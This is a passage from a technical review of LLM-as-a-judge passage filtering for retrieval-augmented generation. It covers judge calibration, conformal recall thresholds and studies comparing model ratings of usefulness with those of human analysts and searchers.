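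*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports overconfidence in tests of 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. One remedy is to train a small classifier on the judge's internal activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that this gives much better calibration than asking the judge for a number, with about a tenth of the computation. The method requires access to these activations, which rules out most commercial models.

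Stated probabilities also cluster on a few round values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right. For every model, a 0–20 scale separated right answers from wrong ones better than the 0–100 scale.

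The clustering limits where a threshold can be set. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on three sets of yes-or-no tasks. Stated confidence took a median of six distinct values, and in the median case 58% of items shared a single value. The paper counted a confident "yes" and an equally confident "no" as one value, so a filter that scores usefulness could have up to twice as many distinct values. Recalibration can't help, because it gives tied items the same new score.

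When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six cases they tried. Token probabilities gave more levels, but for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini between 65% and 94% of items had a confidence above 0.99. Asking ten narrower questions about each item and combining the answers raised the median number of levels to 228. But this improved the ranking in only 4 of 25 cases and took ten times as many model calls.

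In high-stakes filters, problems with a judge's probabilities do the most harm at the bottom of the scale. If a judge never gives a probability below 5%, a threshold of 2% keeps every passage. Jev has a milder version of this problem. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early studies, reports that Jev's probabilities come in steps of one percentage point, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold near 2%.

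### How a conformal threshold works

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold without calibrated probabilities. It needs only a score that tends to be higher for useful passages, and a sample of passages already labelled useful. It works as follows:

1. Score n labelled useful passages that played no part in building or tuning the judge.
2. Choose a miss level α, the largest share of useful passages that the filter may discard.
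3. Calculate k = α × (n + 1), rounded down, and take the k-th lowest score as the cut-off.
4. Keep every new passage that scores at or above the cut-off.

Suppose an analyst has 37 useful passages and accepts a miss level of 10%. Then 0.1 × (37 + 1) is 3.8, which rounds down to 3, so the cut-off is the third-lowest score. If the three lowest scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15, the cut-off is 0.15, even if the other 34 passages all score above 0.8.

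If a new useful passage comes from the same source as the 37, it is equally likely to take any of the 38 places when they are ranked together by score. Only three of those places lie below the cut-off, so the filter has at most a 3/38 (7.9%) chance of discarding the passage. This guarantee holds for any kind of score, but it doesn't limit how many useless passages the filter keeps.

Filtering at a 10% miss level requires at least nine useful examples. With eight, 0.1 × (8 + 1) = 0.9, which rounds down to 0, so there is no cut-off and the filter must keep every passage. A 5% level requires at least 19 useful examples, and a 1% level requires 99. If 2% of a collection is useful, someone would have to label about 450 randomly chosen passages to find nine useful ones and nearly 5,000 to find 99.

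The guarantee also applies only on average across the samples the analyst might have drawn. An unlucky sample of 37 may contain too few low-scoring useful passages, which sets the cut-off too high. Even when every assumption holds, there is about a 27% chance that the filter misses more than 10% of useful passages. A larger sample makes a miss rate far above 10% less likely.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping labelled passages with new ones would not change the statistics. A sample taken only from the top search results breaks this assumption because it misses useful passages worded differently from the question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a related method that removes doubtful claims from generated answers. Its guarantee failed when the data changed or included distracting material, and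 strict settings often left answers empty. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that a shift in the data requires recalibration, and that a stricter threshold alone can't make up for an unreliable scorer.

### Conformal filtering of retrieved passages

Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, applied the method to two retrieval test collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME. They split documents into passages of about 500 characters and used separate topics for setting and testing the cut-off. For NeuCLIR, they had 1,440 passages for setting it and 740 for testing. One version of the filter used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to score passages by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the embeddings of the question and passage align. The other used GPT-4o to rate relevance from 0 to 1.

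Both filters met or slightly exceeded their targets for coverage (recall) at every level from 60% to 95%. Llama 3.3-70B then wrote answers from the passages that remained. The table shows the results on NeuCLIR, where answers written from the unfiltered passages scored 0.69 on a measure of factual quality.

| Target coverage | Text removed, embedding | Answer score, embedding | Text removed, GPT-4o | Answer score, GPT-4o |
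|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

At the 95% target, the filter removed about twice as much text with GPT-4o's scores as with the embedding scores. Compared with no filtering, the gains in answer quality were small but statistically significant at the two stricter targets, while the difference at 80% was not statistically significant.

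GPT-4o gave many passages the same rating, so the cut-off could move only in coarse steps. Lowering the coverage target from 90% to 80% removed no more text, and actual coverage stayed at about 85% to 87% over a range of lower targets. An analyst willing to accept more misses in return for less reading would have gained nothing from these lower targets. With the embedding scores, coverage followed the target more smoothly.

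Thresholds chosen without labels did worse. With a fixed cosine threshold of 0.50, average coverage on NeuCLIR was 76%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between questions. Raising the threshold to 0.60 cut average coverage to 43%. Always keeping the top 30 passages also gave 76% coverage.

The conformal version doesn't remove the variation between questions, because it also applies a single cosine cut-off to all of them. Its guarantee holds only on average, so it doesn't protect any individual question. If ten questions have equally many useful passages, a filter could keep every useful passage for nine questions and none for the tenth, and still reach 90%.

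Llama 3.3-70B, rather than people, labelled the passages used to set the cut-off and those used to test it, and Chakraborty and colleagues checked a 10% sample by hand. The guarantee therefore covers passages that Llama would label relevant. If Llama failed to label a certain kind of evidence as relevant, such as a figure in a footnote, the filter could discard all of it and its measured coverage could still be 95%. A team that needs a guarantee about human judgments has to use human labels.

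### When a recall threshold removes almost nothing

A conformal filter can meet its recall target and still save almost no reading. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, studied an assistant that keeps short summaries of old conversations and can restore the original text when a question needs it. They cut the conversations behind 75 questions into long chunks, giving 1,192 question–chunk pairs. A chunk counted as useful if restoring it alone corrected an answer that Qwen3-14B had got wrong from the summaries, so the label measures model-specific utility. The filter scored chunks with BM25, which measures word overlap, so the experiment did not test a language model's relevance scores as the main filter.

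The researchers labelled 600 pairs and found 37 useful. With an allowed miss rate of 10%, the cut-off was the third-lowest BM25 score among the useful pairs. This cut-off kept 1,096 of the 1,192 candidates, or 92%.

A few low-scoring useful chunks caused this. The cut-off depends only on the lowest-scoring useful chunks, so a small group of them can lower it however high the others score. BM25 also ranked the labelled chunks only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. More labels would not have solved the problem. If the scores of useful chunks kept the same distribution, the filter would still have kept about 90% of candidates even with a very large sample. Rejecting half of them would have required a miss level above 30%.

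The filter had even less effect on what the model read, since the prompt had room for only about four chunks per question. Software added chunks in order of their BM25 scores and skipped any that didn't fit, so almost everything below the cut-off would have been left out anyway. The filter changed one prompt in 75 and cut the input by 0.1%. In a simulation with enough room for every chunk, it cut the input by 7.3%.

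Limited space in the prompt also excluded more useful evidence than the threshold did. In a separate sample of 200 pairs, 12 chunks were clearly useful. One fell below the threshold, and three others passed it but didn't fit in the prompt. The conformal guarantee covers only losses caused by the threshold.

Knight and colleagues call this filter a recall gate. They contrast it with a "budget mode", which sets its cut-off from useless chunks to limit the share of them that pass, but gives no guarantee about the useful ones.

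| Filter | Chunks selected | Input saved | Correct answers out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,192 | 0% | 50 |
| Recall gate, up to 10% of useful chunks missed | 1,096 | 0.1% | 50 |
| Budget mode, up to 20% of useless chunks pass | 271 | 25.7% | 52 |
| Budget mode, up to 10% of useless chunks pass | 136 | 48.9% | 39–40 |
| Summaries only | 0 | 82.3% | 23 |

The looser budget setting cut the input by a quarter with no obvious loss of accuracy. Compared with the unfiltered system, it corrected five wrong answers and introduced three new errors, which is too small a difference to show an improvement. The stricter setting selected no chunks for 21 questions. That might be acceptable for an assistant that can read only a little text, but it is not acceptable in a search for the one document that decides a case.

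Better scores would help the recall gate, but not every model-based score is better. In a smaller test of 150 chunks, a yes-or-no model judge gave its lowest score to some useful chunks, so the cut-off fell to the bottom of the scale and every candidate passed. Another score, which measured how much each chunk changed the model's probability of giving an answer it had sampled earlier, reached an AUROC of about 0.91 and kept 39% to 49% of the chunks. However, the model-based scores took 5.7 GPU-hours to compute for those 150 chunks, while BM25 scored all 1,192 chunks in about two seconds.

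The cut-off is also sensitive to a handful of labels. After a stronger model regraded the answers, a recall gate based on an embedding model kept 966 chunks instead of 1,125. When human graders checked the lowest-scoring useful chunks and the researchers applied the human grades to every affected chunk, the number rose to about 1,100. A team that uses this method should have people check the few labels nearest the cut-off, because those labels determine how much the filter keeps.

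### A precision-first filter in production

Meta's Dear Algo feed filter instead puts precision ahead of recall. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, five of the posts the filter admitted were not fully relevant, but all five were partly relevant.

The filter's precision of 94% (84 of 89 posts) is less certain than it looks. Three people rated each of the 300 posts in the sample, but all three agreed on only 118. Another rater settled 178 of the rest, and the team excluded the other four for lack of evidence. Two initial raters gave the same grade 68% of the time, and their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.25. The team estimated precision at 88% when it used the original ratings and a statistical model of how strict each rater was. It also chose precision as its main measure only after seeing the labels.

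The strict threshold rejected 92 fully relevant posts, 76 of which the judge had given the middle grade. Nearly two-thirds of the middle-grade posts in the sample were fully relevant, so a filter for legal or medical evidence would need to keep posts with that grade.

Wang and colleagues argue that an audit validates only the combination of model version, prompt, grading instructions, scale, decoding settings and threshold that it tested, so a good result doesn't validate a new threshold, even with the same model. Their own audit covered only the three grades, so they describe the posts that the judge scored at 0.8 or above as "judge-qualified" and make no claim about how many a person would find relevant. The audit also covered only public requests, so it doesn't establish how well the judge handles private ones.

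## Comparison with people's ratings of usefulness

Most of the tests described so far compared judges' ratings with relevance labels. Few researchers have measured how well judges reproduce people's ratings of usefulness. For document analysis, the most direct test is UsefulBench, for which Schimanski and colleagues had professionals grade the same passages for both relevance and usefulness. Studies of web search include ratings from the people who did the searching, which UsefulBench lacks.

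### Three analysts and fifteen reports

Three sustainability analysts labelled passages in reports from 15 companies in ten industries. They used 64 queries, each consisting of a topic such as energy efficiency or carbon footprint, a short description and a list of typical keywords. About 20 queries applied to each report. Each analyst read the whole report and picked out passages that might be relevant or useful. The three then discussed their selections and agreed on grades from 0 to 2 for each passage's relevance and usefulness. This produced 1,061 labelled query-passage pairs, or about three for each query in a report.

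A relevance grade of 2 required a strong and direct connection to the topic, while a usefulness grade of 2 required practical value, such as specific numbers, concrete achievements or detailed plans.

| | Not useful (0) | Partly useful (1) | Highly useful (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not relevant (0) | 167 | 0 | 0 | 167 |
| Partly relevant (1) | 87 | 133 | 22 | 242 |
| Highly relevant (2) | 9 | 243 | 400 | 652 |
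| Total | 263 | 376 | 422 | 1,061 |

The two grades differ for 361 passages, about a third of the total. Of these, 243 (22.9% of all passages) are highly relevant but only partly useful. (The paper gives this share as 21.9%, which doesn't match its own table.) Such passages often discuss a topic without giving the specific information the query calls for. Another nine are highly relevant but not useful at all. The paper's example is a sentence from Microsoft about making devices with less waste and carbon impact, which names no measure and gives no figure.

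The 22 passages rated more useful than relevant show that the usefulness grade, as defined, partly measures how concrete a passage is, which is not quite the same as how far it helps to answer the query. For the query on equal opportunity, the analysts were mainly looking for measures aimed at a firm's own employees. A passage giving figures for a social project supporting women in India could still earn a 2 for usefulness because it was specific.

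The table also shows that a perfect relevance filter, which would keep only the 652 highly relevant passages, would retain 400 of the 422 highly useful ones, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 61%. For these passages, the main drawback of filtering by relevance is extra reading, since little evidence would be lost.

### How closely GPT-4.1 matched the analysts

Schimanski and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each prompt contained a query description, one passage and the definitions of either relevance or usefulness. F1 for "any value" counts grades 1 and 2 as positive, and F1 for "top grade" counts only grade 2.

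| Model | Target | Calibration error | AUROC | F1, any value | F1, top grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Relevance | 0.298 | 0.900 | 0.932 | 0.656 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Usefulness | 0.474 | 0.777 | 0.780 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Relevance | 0.171 | 0.927 | 0.955 | 0.775 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Usefulness | 0.216 | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.634 |
| GPT-4.1 | Relevance | 0.097 | 0.932 | 0.954 | 0.834 |
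| GPT-4.1 | Usefulness | 0.170 | 0.852 | 0.911 | 0.704 |

Every model did worse on usefulness than on relevance on every measure in the table. The AUROC figures are the clearest evidence because they don't depend on how common each grade is. GPT-4.1 ranked a negative passage above a positive one about 7% of the time for relevance and 15% for usefulness.

The F1 scores for the top grade are harder to compare because F1 tends to be higher when positives are common, and the analysts gave the top grade to 652 passages for relevance but 422 for usefulness. A program that gave every passage the top grade of 2 would score 0.76 for relevance and 0.57 for usefulness. GPT-4.1's lead over that program was larger for usefulness than for relevance.

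The analysts' own relevance grades are a better baseline. Treating "highly relevant" as a prediction of "highly useful" gives an F1 of 0.74, slightly higher than the 0.70 GPT-4.1 achieved when prompted for usefulness directly.

Larger models helped mainly at the top of the scale. GPT-4.1 mini separated useless passages from the rest as well as the full model did, but was clearly worse at recognising highly useful ones. A high-stakes filter with a low threshold depends on the first of these abilities, so the cheaper model may be good enough for a first pass.

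These results have no human ceiling to compare the models with, because the analysts settled their differences before fixing the labels, and the consensus doesn't show how often one analyst working alone would have matched it. The models tested are also much weaker than the strongest ones of December 2026. Some newer comparisons, such as *NormasTCU* (2026) on a Brazilian Portuguese collection, cover only relevance, so it is unclear how much closer newer models come to people's ratings of usefulness.

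### A score that hides hesitation

The calibration figures depend on a shortcut by Schimanski and colleagues, who multiply the chosen grade by its probability and ignore the probabilities of the other two grades. Four invented passages illustrate this.

| Passage | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Score | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
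| B | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Passages A and B get the same score, although A has an even chance of being highly useful and the model gives B a 100% chance of being only partly useful. The tie between C and D is more dangerous. The model gives C a 60% chance of being at least partly useful and D a 1% chance, but both score zero because the score is the most probable grade times its probability, and that grade is 0 for both. If missing a useful passage is 50 times as bad as reading a useless one, the reader should see C and skip D, but no threshold on this score can separate them.

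The rule also distorts the calibration error. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a middle grade of 1 given with complete certainty becomes 0.5. Calibration error normally compares scores with yes-or-no outcomes. If it does so here, even a judge that graded every passage correctly and with complete certainty would be off by 0.5 on every middle-grade passage, whether those passages counted as positive or negative.

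The analysts gave the middle grade to 376 passages for usefulness and 242 for relevance. The flawless judge would therefore have a calibration error of 0.18 for usefulness and 0.11 for relevance, close to GPT-4.1's 0.170 and 0.097. The difference between GPT-4.1's two figures is weak evidence that its probabilities are less trustworthy for usefulness. A fairer test would add the probabilities of grades 1 and 2 and compare the sum with how often passages were at least partly useful.

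### Ranking whole reports

In practice, a filter has to find the useful passages among everything else in a report. Schimanski and colleagues therefore built a larger set of about 53,000 combinations of report, query and passage. They labelled a passage neither relevant nor useful if the analysts had not selected it. They then compared the GPT-4.1 models with cheaper search methods on the full set.

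The table gives results for usefulness. Ranking quality runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a method for putting the most useful passages near the top of its first ten. The last column gives the share of useful passages among the first 20. (The paper seems to have swapped its headings for precision and recall. The values under "precision" rise as the lists grow longer and are far too high for queries with about three labelled passages each.)

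| Method | Ranking quality, first 10 | Recall, first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word overlap) | 0.423 | 58% |
| BGE-M3 (embeddings) | 0.478 | 71% |
| BM25 and BGE-M3, then a reranking model | 0.472 | 73% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.344 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.466 | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.464 | 71% |

BGE-M3, an open embedding model that costs far less to run, ranked useful passages slightly better than GPT-4.1 and found as many in the first 20. OpenAI's embedding model was poor at putting the best passages first but found the most overall. With any of these methods, a reader who read only the first 20 of the roughly 170 passages in an average report would have missed at least a quarter of the useful ones.

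The scoring rule may have lowered GPT-4.1's result. Most passages in a report are irrelevant to a given query, and all those that the model graded 0 tied at a score of zero, so any useful passage among them would have been ranked arbitrarily. Embedding similarity rarely produces such ties. But ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ni and colleagues got a similar result using GPT-4's stated confidence. They had it rank passages that experts had already picked from other sustainability reports and graded from 1 to 3. On the first five passages, GPT-4 scored 60.9 out of 100, OpenAI's larger embedding model 63.1 and a random order 50.9.

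The labels also limit what this test can show. Schimanski and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst may stop labelling once the information seems sufficient. They argue that this puts a ceiling on the scores but preserves the order of the methods. However, the order could change if one method is better than another at finding passages the analysts skipped, because the test would penalise it for finding them. When Ni and colleagues used a fine-tuned judge to relabel all 43,000 pairs in a similar dataset, it found relevant information that the experts had overlooked. The recall figures above therefore cover only the useful passages that three analysts selected, and the reports may contain more.

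Because of how the labelled passages were selected, a threshold set on them also can't be applied to whole reports. The analysts rated 75% of the labelled passages at least partly useful, but those passages make up only about 1.5% of the larger set. Elkan's correction for prevalence would turn a calibrated probability of 50% on the labelled set into about 0.5% on whole reports. This figure is uncertain, because most of the useless passages in the labelled set are ones that at least one analyst had considered worth a look.

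### Errors from missing expert knowledge

Schimanski and colleagues had two of the three analysts separately review 50 cases in which the model and the analysts disagreed. For each case, the reviewers saw both labels and chose one of three causes for the disagreement.

| Cause | First analyst | Second analyst | Both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear model error | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| Ambiguous description or missing expert knowledge | 30% | 30% | 28% |
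| Error in the human label | 6% | 8% | 6% |

The reviewers chose the same cause in 47 of the 50 cases. However, they had helped make the human labels and knew which label came from the model, so they may have blamed the model too readily. Outside experts who didn't know the source of each label could give a more reliable estimate of the errors in the human labels.

The examples suggest that "missing expert knowledge" covers two problems. Some disagreements arose from conventions that the prompt left out. For example, the analysts recorded environmental certifications such as EMAS, an EU management scheme, under separate queries, so they did not count them as evidence of energy efficiency. A model that sees one query at a time cannot infer this convention, even with expert knowledge of the subject. Adding one sentence to the prompt could resolve every disagreement of this type.

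Other disagreements were about how much weight a fact deserved. The analysts considered reforestation highly valuable evidence for a query about carbon footprints, and the model graded it lower. They also considered an internal guideline favouring video calls to be a measure to reduce business travel. GPT-4.1 surely has information about the link between trees and carbon, but it probably lacked the analysts' view of what matters in a company report, which is harder to write down in advance.

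Ni and colleagues had more success with written definitions. When they added a description of what counted as relevant to each question, GPT-4's F1 for yes-or-no relevance rose from 84.1 to 86.3 out of 100, and it became better at signalling doubt about passages that people had found borderline or disagreed on. But GPT-4 had drafted those definitions, and the human annotators followed them when labelling. The experiment shows that a judge can apply the same written rules as people, which is easier than guessing a profession's unwritten rules.

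### Attempts to improve the judge

Schimanski and colleagues tried several remedies. The table gives their results for usefulness, with F1 averaged over the three grades. For the last three rows, they took examples or training data from nine reports and tested the models on 475 passages from the other six.

| Change | Model | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grades in one prompt | GPT-4.1 | 0.659 → 0.663 | 0.170 → 0.169 |
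| Narrower descriptions | GPT-4.1 | 0.659 → 0.632 | 0.170 → 0.199 |
| Keywords removed | GPT-4.1 | 0.659 → 0.646 | 0.170 → 0.152 |
| Keywords removed | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.640 → 0.617 | 0.216 → 0.119 |
| Ten similar examples added | GPT-4.1 | 0.605 → 0.628 | 0.173 → 0.217 |
| Fine-tuning | Ministral 8B | 0.434 → 0.639 | 0.262 → 0.342 |
| Fine-tuning | Ministral 14B | 0.598 → 0.630 | 0.210 → 0.302 |

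Grading both qualities at once barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy and halved the number of prompts. GPT-4.1 did worse with the narrower descriptions, which specified whether a query concerned a company's targets, its internal actions or the products it sells. Adding detail to a prompt does not help if the detail doesn't match what the experts had in mind.

Removing the keyword lists improved calibration and slightly reduced F1 for the two larger models. The researchers had suspected that keywords encouraged the models to match words instead of assessing the content. But removing the lists barely changed the rankings of whole reports, so the lists probably did little harm to a filter that depends on the order of passages.

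Worked examples had roughly the opposite effect, raising GPT-4.1's F1 but worsening its calibration. Ten labelled passages similar to the one being judged raised F1 by 0.023, while ten random ones raised it by only 0.003.

Fine-tuning produced the largest gain. Training on only 586 labelled passages raised the AUROC of Ministral 8B, a small open model from Mistral, from 0.605 to 0.871, slightly above the 0.829 that GPT-4.1 scored without examples on the same test passages. For a team that sets its own threshold, this gain matters more than the rise in calibration error, which recalibration may correct. The evidence is still thin, since all the test passages came from six reports in the same field and were graded by the same three analysts. A fine-tuned model may reproduce those analysts' grading habits when it is used for someone else.

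Experts can also correct a judge while they use it. *SARA* (Hillebrand, 2026) describes a Microsoft Word add-in for auditors who check sustainability reports against an EU directive with roughly 1,700 requirements. A language model recommends passages for each applicable requirement and predicts whether the report complies. Auditors can override the model, and their decisions carry over to later versions of the report. These corrections record expert knowledge, but an auditor who checks only the recommended passages won't find useful ones that the model missed.

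### Predicting searchers' own ratings

The analysts in UsefulBench graded passages against shared definitions, but an outsider can only guess what a particular searcher needs and already knows. A laboratory study of web search, *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* (2016), found that outside assessors' relevance labels can differ from the usefulness that searchers report.

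Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document*, developed a method called CLUE to predict searchers' ratings. On a four-point scale, it works as follows:

1. The model receives the searcher's goal and all the pages that the searcher clicked for one query. The prompt also gives the reading time for each page, its place in the search results, the order of the clicks and whether this was the last query of the session.
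2. The model writes down its reasons and selects any pages that are very useful. It does this five times with the pages in different orders, and a page selected at least three times gets a 4.
3. The model goes through the remaining pages in the same way, first for "fairly useful" (3) and then for "somewhat useful" (2).
4. Any page left over gets a 1.

The prompt also lists six qualities to consider, such as "detailed" and "specific". The researchers took these from the words searchers used most often when explaining their ratings aloud.

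The table shows how closely different ratings correlated with the searchers' ratings in three laboratory datasets. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement apart from a difference in scale, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Source of the ratings | SIGIR16 | KDD19 | UUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE with GPT-4o, five votes | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| CLUE with GPT-4o, one vote | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
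| GPT-4o grading each page directly | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Outside people rating usefulness | 0.35 | – | – |
| Outside people rating relevance | 0.32 | – | – |

With the same model and information, working down from the top grade did much better than grading each page directly. Using five votes improved the results a little more, with the largest gain on KDD19, where the search tasks were complex. But the method is awkward to combine with a movable threshold, because it produces only four grades and a page's grade can depend on which other pages are in the prompt. The number of votes could provide a finer score, although CLUE uses only the majority.

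Even the best of these correlations, GPT-4o's 0.38, is modest. GPT-4o's grades account for about 15% of the variation in searchers' ratings, and on average they were off by about one grade on the four-point scale. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4o and the outside annotators did about equally well, and that both were poor guides to what a particular searcher found useful. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLUE with GPT-4o can surpass outside annotators, but the SIGIR16 test covered 651 pages, which gives each correlation a sampling error of about 0.03, as large as the difference between GPT-4o's correlation and the annotators'. The annotators also had a slightly smaller average error, 0.92 grades against 0.98.

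A document filter would also have less information than CLUE, because it runs before anyone has opened the passages and so has no reading times or clicks to use. The available evidence suggests that lacking this information reduces agreement with searchers' ratings only modestly. On KDD19, GPT-3.5's relevance labels, made without behavioural data, had a correlation of 0.27 with searchers' usefulness ratings, compared with 0.31 for its CLUE labels.

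Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation*, tested the value of such information more directly on the KDD19 data. With their fullest prompt, which included people's relevance labels, searchers' satisfaction scores and behavioural data, GPT-4o-mini's usefulness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.35 without the behavioural data, 0.32 with relevance labels alone and 0.27 with behavioural data alone.

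Dewan and colleagues also divided the pages into four groups, by high or low relevance and high or low usefulness, and measured the correlation between the models' grades and people's usefulness ratings within each group. For the six models they tested, it ranged from −0.13 to 0.19, and they concluded that models struggle when relevance and usefulness diverge. The test exaggerates the problem because pages in the same group have similar usefulness ratings, which leaves little variation for a model to predict. A model could grade every highly useful page above every less useful one and still show no correlation within any group. A better test would compare a model's average grade for highly relevant, highly useful pages with its average grade for highly relevant, less useful ones.

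In both studies, searchers rated only the pages they clicked, so the datasets contain no ratings for useful pages they skipped because of a dull title or a low ranking.

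## Experiments on whether the chosen passages improve answers

When a model reads the kept passages and writes the answer, researchers can measure usefulness without asking anyone to rate it. They ask the model a question with no passage, ask again with one passage, and compare:

model-specific utility = answer quality with the passage − answer quality without it.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Model A is asked for a firm's CO2 emissions and incorrectly answers 30,000 tonnes. When given a passage with the correct figure of 41,200 tonnes, it answers correctly, so the passage has a utility of 1 − 0 = 1. Model B was trained on the firm's report and gives the right figure without the passage, so for B the same passage has a utility of 1 − 1 = 0. An old report that gives 39,800 tonnes might lead B to replace its correct answer with a wrong one, for a utility of 0 −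 1 = −1.

The tutorial *Beyond Relevance* (2026) contrasts this measure with general utility, the value a passage has for any model. Passages chosen for one model may improve that model's answers but suit other models less well.

### Which passages helped which models

In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to Llama 3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They retrieved 20 passages per question and counted a passage as useful to a model if the model answered wrongly without it and correctly with it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

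| What the model read | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2 | 24.7 | 30.4 |
| All 20 retrieved passages | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.7 |
| Another model's useful passages | 64.4–65.9 | 55.0–60.6 | 60.9–66.8 |
| Passages labelled by people | 70.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Its own useful passages | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.8 |

Each model did best with its own useful passages, but these scores are an upper limit that no filter could reach in practice, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the passages. They selected each passage only after checking that it led that model to the right answer.

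Passages labelled by people came second for all three models. On Natural Questions and a set of Bing queries, only about half of these passages counted as useful to any given model. Some of the rest answered questions the model could already answer, and some contained the answer but the model failed to use it.

The paper concludes that useful passages don't transfer between models, but its definition of "useful" probably explains much of this result. If a model answers a question correctly unaided, no passage counts as useful to that model, so a second model given the first model's useful passages presumably gets nothing to read for that question. Llama answered 76% of TriviaQA questions correctly without passages. With Llama's useful passages, Qwen3-8B scored 73.7%, well below the 87.6% it scored with all 20 retrieved passages. Qwen's score would have dropped even if every passage in Llama's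 set had helped both models equally. A fairer test would use only questions that neither model can answer alone.

Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to pick passages that would help with the answer and were new to the model, on six question sets. The best prompt for each model reached an F1 of only 50% to 54%, and the models often picked passages when none would help.

These selections hardly improved the answers. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B scored 58.4% with all 20 passages and 58.6% with its own selection. Exchanging selections also made little difference, as Llama scored 59.0% with its own and 60.2% with Qwen3-14B's. The models seem to have picked passages that would help readers in general, largely regardless of what information they themselves lacked. A filter for human readers needs to pick passages in this general way.

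Attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, could not replace asking the model which passages were useful. Ranking passages by the attention that Llama or Qwen3-8B gave them while answering worked worse than keeping the search engine's order.

### Judging with a draft answer

The prompts in that study came from an earlier paper by the same group, *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model treats "useful" differently from "relevant". The group gave GPT-3.5 Turbo sets of ten passages. In each set, at least one passage contained the answer, and the others either covered the subject without answering the question or contained a planted false answer.

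On Natural Questions, asking for useful passages instead of relevant ones raised precision from 37% to 57% and left recall at about 73%. On the Bing questions, precision rose only from 33% to 37%, while recall fell from 85% to 64%. The way the false passages were made may explain part of the difference. For Natural Questions, software had swapped a name or date in the true passage, which often left the text incoherent, whereas a model had written fluent false passages for the Bing questions.

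Format mattered even more for recall. When GPT-3.5 judged one Natural Questions passage at a time, it found 93% of the right passages with 22% precision. When it selected from the whole list, it found 73% with 57% precision. Selecting from the list gave a higher F1, but a reader who must not miss evidence would prefer judging passages one at a time.

Asking the model to answer the question before judging the passages improved its selections in most formats. The draft answer gives the model something to check each passage against.

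Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *An Iterative Utility Judgment Framework Inspired by Philosophical Relevance via LLMs*, turned this into a loop called ITEM:

1. The model drafts an answer from all the candidate passages.
2. It selects the passages that are useful for producing that draft.
3. It writes a new draft from the selected passages alone.
4. It judges all the candidates again, using the new draft.
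5. The loop stops when the selection no longer changes, or after three rounds.

A longer version also reranks the passages by relevance in each round. On the ten-passage test from Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's F1 was 59% when it selected passages directly and 66% when it wrote the draft and the selection in one output. Writing them in separate steps raised F1 to 72%. Three rounds raised it to 74%, or 76% with reranking. Most of the gain therefore came from writing the draft first and selecting passages in a separate step.

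ITEM also did about as well as a model's built-in reasoning and took less time. Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 56% with reasoning switched on, taking 31 seconds per question. With reasoning off and the longer version of ITEM, it reached the same F1 in 7 seconds per question.

Better selection again improved answers only slightly. GPT-3.5 gave exactly the accepted answer to 46.5% of Natural Questions when it was given all the retrieved passages, 49.7% when given the passages ITEM selected, and 66.4% when given the passages known to contain the answer.

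These averages don't measure a danger that arises in high-stakes work. If the judge's draft answer is wrong, the judge may rate a passage that contradicts it as useless. For example, an analyst's judge that drafts "41,200 tonnes" could reject the footnote that corrects the figure, because the footnote doesn't help to produce the draft. It would be safer to prompt the judge to select passages that conflict with the draft as well.

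### Training a search engine on model labels

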